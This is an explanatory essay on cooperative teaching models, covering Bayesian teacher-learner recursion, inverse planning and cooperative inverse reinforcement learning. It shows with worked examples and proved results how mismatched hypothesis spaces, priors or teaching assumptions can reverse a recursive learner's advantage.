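# Shared hypothesis spaces as an assumption of cooperative teaching models

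## How teaching models work and what teacher and learner must share

Cooperative teaching models use probability to describe how a teacher should choose examples for a learner and what the learner should conclude from them. Cognitive scientists proposed these models to explain how people learn so much from so little evidence, and roboticists have adopted them for machines that must infer what a person wants. Unlike most models of learning, they assume that someone chose the examples for a purpose, and the learner treats that fact as further evidence.

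Suppose one player thinks of a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, and another player has to guess the rectangle. If the points are chosen at random, the guesser cannot be certain until six particular points have been marked, four just beyond the edges and two at the inner corners, as Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths observe in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014). If a helpful player chooses the points, two are enough for a strong guess, because she will put them in opposite corners and the guesser will expect her to. The guesser is right to expect this only if both players consider the same rectangles and find them about equally plausible at the start. The models assume this agreement, but real teachers and learners may lack it. It is then far from clear that a learner who expects to be taught still does better than one who takes the examples at face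 value.

### Hypotheses, priors and likelihoods

In a smaller example from Shafto, Goodman and Frank's *Learning from others*, Bob has a box with two buttons, A and B, and a light. He presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. An onlooker wants to know how the box works.

Each answer she considers is a *hypothesis*, written h. She has four: A alone works the light, B alone works it, only the two together work it, or neither does. Together they make up her *hypothesis space*. Her *prior*, P(h), is the probability she gives each hypothesis before Bob touches anything, and a quarter apiece will do. The *likelihood*, P(d | h), is the probability of the data d, here the press and the light, if h were true. Bayes' rule turns these into the *posterior*, her probability for each hypothesis once she has seen the data:

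P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ in the space, so the posterior of any one hypothesis depends on which others the learner considers.

Suppose Bob knows nothing about the box and picks at random among four actions: press nothing, press A, press B, or press both. He then presses both with probability 1/4 under every hypothesis. If he does and the light comes on, the onlooker can rule out "neither" and assigns 1/3 to each of the other three hypotheses. Now suppose instead that Bob knows the box and wants some light. If both buttons are necessary, he will press both. If A alone is enough, he might press A or both, so the probability that he presses both is only 1/2, and the same goes for B. The onlooker's posterior is now 1/2 for "both needed" and 1/4 for each single button. She has seen the same action and the same light, but the likelihood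 has changed because she explains Bob's choice differently.

Bob isn't trying to tell her anything in either case. Someone who does not choose examples or actions in order to inform is a *literal teacher*, and a *literal learner* assumes that the examples come from such a person. Shafto and colleagues contrast two kinds of random sampling that a literal teacher of concepts or words might use. Under *weak sampling*, a speaker picks one of the n objects in a room at random and says truthfully whether it is a cat, so every hypothesis that fits the label gives the data the same probability, 1/n. Under *strong sampling*, the speaker picks at random from among the cats. The probability of a particular cat is then one over the number of cats, so the learner comes to favour narrow concepts over broad ones.

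### The two equations of teaching

Now let Bob catch the onlooker's eye, draw her attention to the box, and press both buttons. He is teaching, and what he should press depends on what she will make of it. The model in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* consists of two statements. Write Teacher(d | h) for the probability that the teacher shows d when h is the truth, and Learner(h | d) for the learner's posterior:

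Teacher(d | h) ∝ Learner(h | d)^α

Learner(h | d) ∝ Teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing by a total makes the probabilities add up to one, over the possible examples in the top line and over the hypotheses in the bottom line. The teacher favours examples that would leave the learner believing the truth. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using as her likelihood the probability that the teacher would choose the example under each hypothesis. A teacher who chooses this way is a *recursive teacher*, and a learner who interprets examples this way is a *recursive learner*. Many papers call both "pedagogic", and some call the learner "pragmatic".

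The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors examples that would convince the learner of h. At α = 0 the learner's beliefs have no effect, and the teacher picks evenly among all examples that are true of h, which is random sampling again. At α = 1 the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief in h it would produce. As α grows without limit, the teacher shows only the most convincing examples. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 for all the results in their paper.

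Each equation depends on the other's solution, so one solves them iteratively, usually starting with a literal learner. In the box example, this learner counts only presses that light the lamp. She would be certain of "A alone" if Bob pressed A, and would give it a probability of 1/3 if he pressed both. With α = 1, if Bob wants to teach "A alone", he therefore presses A with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and both with probability 1/4. If both buttons are needed, he must press both. A learner who knows how Bob chooses and sees him press both gives "both needed" a posterior probability of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3.

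Bob can foresee this more sophisticated learner and adjust to her, and she can foresee the adjustment. Her probability for "both needed" is 2/3 after the first round, then rises to 7/9, 5/6 and 13/15 in the following rounds, and slowly approaches 1. It rises faster with a more determined teacher, already reaching 5/6 in the first round when α = 2. When α = 0, it is 1/2, the same as for the Bob who only wanted light.

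By the end of the process, the learner is sure of something that the evidence alone does not settle. Theorists of teaching call a set of examples a *teaching set* for a hypothesis if it rules out every other hypothesis in the learner's space. Pressing A alone and getting light is a teaching set for "A alone". Pressing both is not a teaching set for any hypothesis, since three hypotheses fit that evidence. The recursive learner can still decide among them by also considering what Bob did not do, reasoning that he would have pressed only A if A had been enough.

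The equations describe where ideal teachers and learners end up. Shafto and colleagues do not suppose that people run this loop in their heads, and some quicker mental process might produce the same result. The equations also have more than one solution. Different starting points can lead to different stable arrangements between teacher and learner, so selecting one requires specifying how the teacher would initially choose examples.

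*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) represents the same process as a table with a row for each possible set of examples and a column for each hypothesis. When all priors are uniform, the learner's step rescales every row to add up to one, the teacher's step does the same for every column, and the two steps alternate until the table stops changing. The paper calls the starting table a "shared likelihood" and a "common convention". It also describes a neighbouring field, *machine teaching*, in the same terms. In machine teaching, the teacher goes through the loop once, always chooses the single best example, and faces a learner who does not reason about the teacher.

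### Actions in place of examples

A good deal of teaching happens by doing, and a person who demonstrates a task has a goal of her own besides any wish to inform. To read a goal off an action the learner needs a likelihood for actions. The usual source is *inverse planning*, which means asking what goals or rewards would make the observed behaviour sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin from a standard model of planning in which an agent moves through a set of situations, pays a small cost for each step, and stops paying when it reaches its goal. They then assume that the agent chooses well but not perfectly:

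P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action, given the goal)

The value of an action is minus the total cost the agent can expect if it takes that action. As β increases, the agent goes from wandering to nearly always taking the best route. At β = 2, an action worth one unit more than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. To infer the agent's goal from an observed path, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the path under each goal by the prior probability of that goal.

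The prior assigns a probability to each goal, and the observer cannot infer a goal that it leaves out. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who believes that people pursue one fixed destination can explain her behaviour only by assuming that she walks erratically, with a low β. An observer who allows for changing goals could suppose that she changed her mind, and one who allows for errands on the way could suppose that she remembered a letter she had to post. In their experiments, the researchers gave participants a cover story about aliens walking through mazes towards marked goals, so that every participant knew the possible goals in advance.

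Roboticists use the same likelihood but replace the goal with a reward function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the person wants it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) defines a literal human as someone who gives a demonstration with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A literal robot inverts that model to estimate the reward. The recursive human picks demonstrations based on what the literal robot would infer from them, and the recursive robot inverts that choice. These are the two equations of teaching, with inverse planning as the starting point of the loop.

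*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game to explain why a person who has a job to do would bother to teach. (In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) The game has two players, a human and a robot. Its definition lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. It also includes a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function that depends on the parameter θ, an initial distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. From then on, both players see the state and each other's moves, and both receive the same reward, which is determined by θ.

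Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it, even though teaching is not part of the game's rules. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which adopts the same definition, says the game is called "cooperative" because the human has this incentive to act informatively and so make the robot more useful.

A toy example from the 2016 paper shows how the incentive changes behaviour. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human's preference for paperclips over staples is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the joint reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The human first makes two items, in any mix. The robot observes this choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Before observing the choice, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

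A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she were alone she would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples infers a real preference for them and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ, one of each leads to a total of 51, two staples to 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips to 92θ, so one of each is the best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this same range in the best joint solution of the game, whereas a literal demonstrator would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5.

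### Where the sharing comes in

So far "the" hypothesis space and "the" prior have appeared as if there were one of each. There are in fact at least two, since they sit in two heads. Writing out one trip round the loop shows where the copies are. Let L be the literal likelihood with which the loop begins. The recursive teacher's rule is then

Teacher(d | h) ∝ [ L(d | h) P(h) / Σ L(d | h′) P(h′) ]^α

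Everything inside the brackets is the teacher's simulation of the learner, so the likelihood L, the prior P and the hypotheses h′ in the sum are the teacher's assumptions about what the learner has in mind. When Bob calculates that pressing both buttons would leave the onlooker assigning probability 1/3 to "A alone", he is assuming that she considers three remaining possibilities equally likely.

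To judge what it means that Bob pressed both, the onlooker needs the same quantity, the probability that he would do so if A alone were enough. She cannot observe this directly, so she reconstructs his simulation of her using her own list, prior and L. If these match Bob's, she gets the correct figure, 1/4. If they do not, she misjudges how Bob chooses and applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong likelihood. Each further round of reasoning adds another nested model, such as his model of her model of his model of her.

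The copies also have to agree roughly on α, since she can infer more from a determined teacher's choice than from the same choice by a careless one. She also has to know which examples were available to Bob. If button A were stuck, she could learn nothing from his not pressing it alone.

Shafto and colleagues list "a common prior belief distribution" among the things that anyone applying their model must specify, alongside the hypotheses, the possible examples and the teacher's initial way of choosing. They also give a reason for not having the teacher always choose the single best example. That policy may be ideal for a teacher who perfectly knows the learner's hypothesis space, prior and likelihood, but it is fragile if the teacher is mistaken about any of them. A moderate α hedges against such errors by spreading the teacher's choices over several good examples. The hedge is limited because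 it changes only the teacher's choices, and the learner still interprets the examples using her own copy of the calculation.

In the cooperative game, both players know Θ and P₀ by definition, because these are part of the game's description. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "both actors know a prior distribution over possible reward functions". The human's only private knowledge is the value of θ. In their simulations, a simulated human steers a robot over a grid whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features of each location. Both parties also know in advance where the features are centred, but only the human knows the weights.

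The same authors concede a further idealisation. The best joint solution assumes that the two agents agree on their strategies before the human sees θ. The authors say that programming both agents with such a plan is clearly infeasible in reality, and they leave open how two independent agents would arrive at compatible strategies.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Teacher and learner can fall out of step in ways that call for different remedies, and it helps to have separate names for them.

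In a *prior mismatch*, the two consider the same hypotheses but give them different probabilities. The onlooker may have grown up around machinery with two-handed safety switches and think "both needed" very likely from the start, while Bob assumes that she has no opinion. In the office supplies example, the robot might expect most people to have a θ just under one half. It would then make 50 of each even after seeing two staples, so the human with θ = 0.49 would have made her small sacrifice unnecessarily.

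A *space mismatch* is more fundamental, because one party considers hypotheses that the other does not consider at all. The onlooker might wonder whether the box responds to how long Bob holds the buttons. Bob has never thought of this possibility, so he does nothing to rule it out. The two parties can also differ in the features from which they build hypotheses. In the office-supplies game, every θ represents a trade-off between paperclips and staples. If the human also dislikes the machine's noise, no value of θ can represent that, and the robot will attribute anything she does to avoid the noise to her preference between paperclips and staples.

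A *level mismatch* occurs when the learner thinks she is being taught but the demonstrator is not trying to teach, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan illustrate it with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and wants to know whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human, who is not teaching, is equally likely to take either route, while a recursive human, who is teaching, always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human keep to the pavement. If it assumes the human is literal, its probability that grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it assumes the human is teaching, that probability rises to 1, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. The robot will therefore be overconfident if it mistakes a literal human for a teacher, and underconfident if it makes the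 opposite mistake. Both errors can occur even when the human and robot agree entirely on the hypotheses and their priors.

A literal learner also needs the truth in her hypothesis space. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and so does one she has never thought of. The observer who believes in fixed destinations will never discover that the woman in the street changed her mind, however long he watches. The literal learner also needs a reasonably accurate model of how evidence arises when nobody is teaching. For inverse planning, that means a reasonable β and a correct idea of what the demonstrator could have done. A learner who assumes strong sampling will go wrong if the examples were not random draws from the concept.

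The learner does not need to know what the teacher, Bob, believes about her, because her likelihood does not include his model of her. He may be quite wrong about which possibilities she has in mind or how she weighs them. This does not impair her interpretation of the evidence, although the examples he picks may be less useful to her. She is safer still under weak sampling, where a truthful example rules out the hypotheses that conflict with it and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so it can never lower the probability she assigns to the truth.

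The recursive learner has no such guarantee. Suppose A alone works the light, and Bob presses both buttons without thinking because he assumes the learner already knows that B does nothing and that one button is enough. If the learner assumes Bob just wanted light, the probability of "A alone" stays at 1/4. If the learner treats the press as a lesson and runs the recursion to its limit, that probability falls towards zero, even though what Bob did is consistent with "A alone".

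## A worked example in which mismatched alternatives reverse the advantage

An imaginary machine is enough to show how a recursive learner's extra certainty can work against her. The machine starts when someone puts a working block on top of it, and there are three blocks to try, A, B and C. Three hypotheses are in play:

- h1: only A starts the machine.
- h2: A starts it, and so does B.
- h3: only C starts it.

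The teacher knows which of these is true and shows the learner one block that works. The learner begins with a prior of 1/3 on each. The example is invented, and its figures are calculated from the two equations of teaching with α = 1. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with a similar machine in *When teaching breaks down* and found that teachers misjudged which hypotheses learners had in mind.

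### When both consider the same hypotheses

A literal teacher picks at random among the working blocks. Under h1 he always shows A, under h3 he always shows C, and under h2 he shows A or B with equal probability. If a literal learner sees B or C, she knows the answer. If she sees A, the likelihoods are 1 for h1 and 1/2 for h2, so she gives h1 a probability of 2/3 and h2 1/3.

A recursive teacher who wants to convey h2 calculates that that learner would give h2 probability 1/3 after seeing block A and probability 1 after seeing block B, so he shows B with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and A with probability 1/4. A recursive learner who sees A reasons that he would probably have shown her B if B worked. She therefore gives h1 probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

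Further rounds raise that figure to 6/7, then 8/9, and on towards 1. The limit is 1 because of a theorem from Yang and colleagues. With as many examples as hypotheses and uniform priors, the rounds converge to perfect communication exactly when there is only one way to give each hypothesis a different example that fits it. Here h1 must have A and h3 must have C, which leaves B for h2.

Yang and colleagues measure a learner's success by the probability it finally assigns to the truth, averaged over the examples the teacher might show and then over the hypotheses. When h2 is true, the average over examples is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3 for a literal pair and 1/4 × 1/5 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.8 for a recursive pair. The table also includes a literal learner with a recursive teacher.

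| True hypothesis | Literal teacher, literal learner | Recursive teacher, literal learner | Recursive teacher, recursive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| h2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| h3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.867 |

When h2 is true, all of the improvement comes from the teacher showing B more often. The learner's recursive reasoning slightly hurts her here, because she is more strongly misled when he does show A. She loses 0.033 on h2 but gains 0.133 on h1, so on average she does better than the literal learner.

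### A teacher who has never thought of h1

Now suppose h2 is true, but the teacher has never considered that A might work and B might not. His list contains only h2 and h3. When he simulates the learner, either block rules out h3 and leaves her certain of h2. The two blocks look equally good to him, so he shows each half the time, and a larger α would not change this.

The learner still has all three hypotheses. If she is literal, her expected probability on h2 is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.667. If she is recursive, it is 1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.6. More rounds of reasoning lower it further, to 0.571, then 0.556, and towards a limit of 0.5, where she is right when she sees B but certain of something false when she sees A.

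She goes wrong because she takes the teacher's choice of A over B as a sign that B does not work, when he did not see A and B as different options. When he shows her A, which is a true and relevant fact about the machine, her probability for h2 drops from 1/3 to 1/5, while the literal learner's stays at 1/3.

Listeners face the same risk in conversation. On hearing that some of the guests have left, people usually conclude that not all of them have, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In *Knowledge and implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller model this inference and predict that it depends on what the speaker knows. A speaker who hasn't checked every room might say "some" even if all the guests have left, so the listener has less reason to conclude that any remain. Our teacher, by contrast, knows that B works but doesn't know that the learner will infer anything from his leaving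 it out.

The literal learner does better because she assumes that a teacher of h2 picks at random between A and B, and this teacher happens to do so. *Pedagogical learning* (2017), which compared literal and recursive learners on rules for matching text, attributes the recursive learner's advantage to "a more accurate model of how the data are generated". With this teacher, the literal learner has the more accurate model. The teacher wants to teach, but he chooses as a literal teacher would, and a recursive learner paired with a literal teacher comes last in the general ranking that Milli and Dragan prove.

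Judging by h2 alone would be a little unfair, since the literal learner was slightly ahead there even in the matched case. But the reversal also holds when we average over the hypotheses this teacher could be teaching, which are only h2 and h3 because he has never thought of h1. The literal learner then scores 0.833 and the recursive learner 0.8. The recursive learner's deficit on h2 has doubled to 0.067, and it no longer has the gain on h1 that offset the smaller deficit in the matched case.

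Both learners would still guess h1 after seeing A, but their different levels of confidence can lead them to different decisions. Suppose A goes missing, and each learner will fetch B from the next room only if she thinks it has at least a one-in-four chance of working. The literal learner fetches B, but the recursive learner gives it only a one-in-five chance, so she doesn't fetch it and never learns whether it works.

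A single invented example can show that mismatched hypothesis spaces can reverse the advantage, but not how often they do. The reversal here depends on the teacher overlooking h1, the one hypothesis that gives his choice between A and B its meaning. If he had overlooked h3 instead, he would have chosen between A and B just as he did in the matched case, because C was never a rival to either, and the recursive learner would have kept her lead.

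A learner who suspects that her teacher has overlooked a hypothesis could hedge. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) describes a listener who is unsure which alternatives a speaker has in mind and averages over the possible sets, though it leaves open how best to model this. Suppose our learner thinks that a teacher of h2 is as likely as not to have overlooked h1. The probability that he shows A under h2 is then halfway between 1/4 and 1/2, or 3/8, and when she sees A she gives h2 a probability of 3/11. With the oblivious teacher, the probability she gives the truth averages 0.636, which recovers about half of what the recursive learner lost. However, this method requires her to consider the shorter list of hypotheses that he might be using.

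### The same hypotheses with different priors

Now suppose the teacher's list includes h1 again, and the teacher and learner differ only in the priors they assume. The learner's priors are 1/2 for h1, 1/6 for h2 and 1/3 for h3. The teacher believes she finds all three equally likely, so under h2 he shows A with probability 1/4, as he did at the start.

Seeing A multiplies the learner's odds on h1 against h2 by the probability of A under h1, which is 1, divided by its probability under h2. For this teacher, the probability under h2 is 1/4, so the correct multiplier is 4 and the odds should rise from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1. The literal learner thinks the probability under h2 is 1/2, so she multiplies by 2 and reaches 6 to 1.

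The recursive learner assumes that the teacher shares her prior. She infers that a literal learner who saw A would put only 1/7 on h2, so a teacher of h2 would show A one time in eight. She therefore multiplies her prior odds by 8 and reaches 24 to 1. The literal learner underestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of two, and the recursive learner overestimates it by the same factor.

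If h1 is true, the teacher shows A, and the recursive learner assigns the truth a probability of 24/25 = 0.96, compared with 6/7 = 0.857 for the literal learner. If h2 is true, the expected probability on the truth is 1/4 × 1/25 + 3/4 = 0.76 for the recursive learner and 1/4 × 1/7 + 3/4 = 0.786 for the literal learner. By this measure, the recursive learner seems to do better overall, because it gains about 0.10 under h1 and loses only about 0.03 under h2.

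However, that measure penalises confident mistakes only lightly. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it the linear score and warn against it "despite its intuitive appeal". A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by stating what she believes. The linear score is not strictly proper, because someone who is 60 per cent sure of one of two answers expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if she says so, and 0.6 if she claims to be certain.

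Two standard rules that pass are the quadratic (or Brier) score, which adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, and the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability placed on the true hypothesis. The next table shows all three rules as penalties, so smaller is better. It covers cases where h1 or h2 is true, first with the two equally common and then with h1 three times as common, as the learner believes.

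| Penalty | Equally common: literal | Equally common: recursive | h1 three times as common: literal | h1 three times as common: recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Quadratic | 0.204 | 0.232 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| Logarithmic | 0.320 | 0.423 | 0.237 | 0.232 |

The linear score favours the recursive learner whether h1 and h2 are equally common or the learner's prior is correct. Under the other two rules, the literal learner scores clearly better if the hypotheses are equally common, because the correct odds after seeing A are then 4 to 1, and its 6 to 1 is much closer to that than the recursive learner's 24 to 1. If the learner's prior is correct, the literal learner scores slightly worse. The correct odds are then 12 to 1, and both learners are off by a factor of two.

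Which learner is better off under a prior mismatch therefore depends on how much harm a confident error does, whose prior is nearer the truth, and the direction of the disagreement. For example, a recursive learner who favoured h2 by 3 to 1 would multiply her odds on h1 by 2⅔ after seeing A, which is closer to the correct factor of 4 than the literal learner's 2.

Deeper reasoning magnifies the error when the learner favours h1. With one more round of reasoning by both, the correct multiplier is 6 but she uses 26, and after another round the correct one is 8 but she uses 80. The teacher's choices sharpen slowly because he thinks she starts from even odds, while she expects them to sharpen quickly because she thinks he knows she favours h1.

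Linguists have met a related difficulty in the standard recursive model of conversation, which assumes that the speaker knows the listener's prior. If someone asks who came to the party, the answer "Mary did" suggests that nobody else came, much as A suggested that only A works. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) shows that a sufficiently lopsided prior can reverse this inference. If everyone knows that Mary and Peter nearly always go out together, a speaker who means both can say "Mary did" and trust the listener to infer that Peter came too, but a speaker who means only Mary should add "but not Peter". The model then predicts that hearing "Mary did" will make listeners more confident that Peter came than they were beforehand.

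Cremers and colleagues tested this and found no such reading among their participants, although the prior did affect how speakers phrased things. The best-fitting models blocked some information from passing between speaker and listener, or made one of them less than rational. This is some evidence against people reasoning from a fully shared prior, but it isn't decisive, because the best models also built the "only" meaning into the grammar of the sentence, so listeners could get that meaning without reasoning about the speaker.

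### A learner who lacks the true hypothesis

In the last version, h2 is true and the teacher has the full list, but the learner considers only h1 and h3, at even odds. If he shows A, she becomes certain that h1 is true, whether she is literal or recursive. A fits only h1 on her list, so reasoning about why he chose it doesn't change her conclusion.

If he shows block B, as the recursive teacher does three times out of four, both her hypotheses give the example a probability of zero. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, so the result is undefined. If she assumed that the machine occasionally starts for no reason, equally often under either hypothesis, block B would leave her where she began, at even odds between two false hypotheses.

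Block B at least gives her reason to suspect that her list of hypotheses is incomplete, whereas block A leaves her sure that B doesn't work. But neither teaching equation has a step for adding a hypothesis, so she cannot infer h2 by reinterpreting his choice.

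## What has been proved about teachers and learners who disagree

In the example with the three blocks, a recursive learner loses her lead because the teacher overlooks one hypothesis. A single example cannot show how large a disagreement must be before it does harm, or whether further lessons would repair the damage. Several theorems address these questions, but their results seem to conflict. Some show that cooperative teaching is stable, so a small difference between teacher and learner does little harm. Others show that a teacher who doesn't know which hypotheses the learner considers may have to give her every possible example.

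### Teaching as the scaling of a table

The stability results start from the table of Yang and colleagues, in which the learner and teacher take turns, the learner rescaling the rows and the teacher rescaling the columns. Mathematicians call this procedure *Sinkhorn scaling* and had studied it for decades before anyone applied it to teaching.

This case uses two of the blocks, A and B, and two hypotheses. Under h1, only A starts the machine, and under h2, both blocks do. The number 1 marks an example that fits a hypothesis.

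| Example | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

Repeated scaling moves this table towards one in which A stands for h1 alone and B for h2 alone.

Multiplying a whole row or column by some number does not change the final table, because the rescaling cancels it. Scaling also preserves the *cross-ratio*, which in a two-by-two table is the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product on the other. If all four entries are positive, the final table has some number p in two opposite corners and 1 − p in the other two. The starting table's cross-ratio determines p, because it must equal p²/(1 − p)².

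In larger tables, a "diagonal" is any way of pairing each example with a different hypothesis that it fits. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that scaling converges for a table of any shape, as long as every row and column has a positive entry. For square tables that allow a complete pairing, they also prove that two tables with the same cross-ratios converge to the same limit. A teacher and learner can therefore start from quite different numbers and still end in full agreement. For example, one may think A is much handier to show than B while the other does not, but this difference only multiplies a row by a constant, which leaves the cross-ratios unchanged.

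### What a small difference costs

Wang and colleagues then change one entry of the table by an amount ε and ask how far the end point moves. If the entry belongs to no complete pairing, either before or after the change, the end point doesn't move, however large ε is. In the table above, pairing A with h2 would leave B for h1, which B doesn't fit, so the top right entry could be 1 or 100 without affecting the outcome. For the other entries, they use a theorem Sinkhorn published in 1972, which shows that the end point depends continuously on the table. Its movement therefore approaches zero as ε does.

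A three-by-three table illustrates this. Every hypothesis in it fits two of the three examples, and scaling gives each fitting pair a value of 1/2. Raising one of the 1s to 1.5 moves the final entries by at most 0.034, whereas raising a 0 to 0.5 moves one of them by 0.155. Raising that 0 to only 0.1 still moves an entry by 0.044, more than raising the 1 to 1.5 does. In this table, at least, a disagreement about what an example rules out changes the final entries more than a disagreement about how well it fits.

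Continuity alone doesn't limit how fast the end point can move, and Wang and colleagues note that in general the movement is not bounded by any fixed multiple of ε. In the two-block example, suppose the teacher uses the table above, but the learner thinks that B might occasionally start the machine even under h1, so she has ε where he has 0. Her cross-ratio is 1/ε, which gives p = 1/(1 + √ε). At ε = 0.01, p is 0.909, and at ε = 0.0001 it is 0.990. In the second case, a difference of 0.0001 has moved p by about 0.01, and the magnification grows as ε shrinks.

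The disagreement still lowers the learner's accuracy only modestly. This teacher always shows A for h1 and B for h2, and with ε = 0.01 the learner assigns the true hypothesis a probability of 0.909. A literal teacher and learner who agreed exactly about these two hypotheses would average only 2/3, and the recursive learner would not fall that low until ε reached 1/4. If all disagreements were of this kind, she could safely assume that she was being taught.

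Overlooking a hypothesis is a different kind of change because it removes a column. The continuity theorem compares tables with the same columns, so it gives no guarantee about this change. Removing a column also can't be treated as the extreme case of shrinking its entries. If every entry for h1 shrinks to a millionth of its size, rescaling restores the column and the end point is exactly the same, but rescaling can't restore a column that has been removed.

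### A course of lessons

Teachers usually give more than one example, and later examples might correct early misunderstandings. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) extends the model to a sequence of examples. After each example, the learner's posterior becomes her prior for the next. Both parties then rescale the table again, this time so that each column's sum is proportional to the learner's current belief in that hypothesis. The paper compares this method with ordinary Bayesian inference, in which a literal teacher draws every example from the same fixed probabilities and a literal learner knows them.

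The assumptions are that all entries in the teacher's and learner's tables are positive, there are at least as many examples as hypotheses, and no column is a multiple of another. The teacher's table must also be a scaled version of the learner's, so that both have the same cross-ratios, and the teacher must know the learner's prior. He can then work out what she believes after every example without asking her.

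Under these conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that the learner converges on the truth if she initially gave it a probability above zero, and they derive a formula for her long-run speed. In an example from their appendix, h1 produces examples d1 and d2 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, while h2 produces each with probability 1/2. The learner starts with even odds, h1 is true, and the teacher happens to show d1 twice. The literal learner's probability for h1 rises to 0.6 and then 0.692, and the recursive learner's to 0.634 and then 0.758. By the speed formulas for the two pairs, the odds on h1 eventually grow by about 14 per cent per example for the literal pair and 15 per cent for the recursive pair.

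The evidence that recursive pairs are faster in general comes from simulations. Wang and colleagues generated random tables of many sizes, with up to 50 rows, and computed both speeds for each. At every size, the recursive pair was faster on average and in more than half the tables. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster in all of the hundred million they drew at each size. It also did better over short courses. With 20 examples and 20 hypotheses, the recursive learner's average belief in the truth was higher after five lessons and after thirty, and it varied less from one course to another.

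### When the teacher misjudges the learner's prior

The same paper then drops the assumptions about sharing and proves one theorem, about a recursive learner who receives examples picked uniformly at random. Her average belief in each hypothesis, over all the sequences she might see, never changes. But in any one sequence she becomes practically certain of one hypothesis, and the probability that she settles on a given hypothesis equals her initial belief in it.

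A recursive teacher eventually picks examples evenly at random, because once he calculates that the learner is convinced of the truth, he has no reason to prefer one example to another. If she has instead become convinced of something false, she expects a teacher of that falsehood to be picking evenly by now, so his behaviour confirms her mistake.

Wang and colleagues simulated what happens when the teacher's estimate of the learner's prior is wrong. They combined five random three-by-three tables with five estimates, and three four-by-four tables with three estimates, and gave the learner hundreds of actual priors in each case. Each result came from 10,000 courses of lessons. The success rate, which they define as the learner's average belief in the truth in the long run, fell roughly in a straight line as her prior moved away from the teacher's estimate.

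From this they conjecture, but have not proved, a lower limit on the success rate. If the two priors are less than ε apart and the teacher thinks the learner gives the truth a probability t, the success rate should exceed 1 − ε/t. At a distance of 0.07, the limit would be 79 per cent if t is 1/3 and 64 per cent if t is 0.194, the lowest value in their three-by-three cases.

The simulations also showed a ceiling on the success rate, proportional to the probability the learner assigns to the truth at the start. A short calculation from the paper's definitions explains this ceiling. Let t₀ be the probability the teacher thinks she assigns to the truth at the start, and tₖ his estimate after k examples. Let l₀ be the probability she actually assigns to it at the start. With n possible examples, the teacher picks each next example with probability 1/n times the ratio of his new estimate to his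 old one. Over a sequence of k examples, these ratios multiply to tₖ/t₀. Since tₖ is at most 1, any sequence is at most 1/t₀ times as likely as it would be if he picked evenly at random. Under even picking, her average belief in the truth would stay at l₀, so with this teacher it can never exceed l₀/t₀.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the teacher thinks the learner gives the truth a probability of 1/2 when she really gives it 1/4. The ceiling is then 1/2, and with a shared table she reaches it exactly. Half of all courses leave her certain of the truth and the other half leave her certain of the falsehood, however long they go on. A literal teacher and learner avoid this problem because ordinary Bayesian inference reaches the truth from any prior that doesn't exclude it, and the literal teacher doesn't use the learner's prior, so a mistake about it can't affect his teaching.

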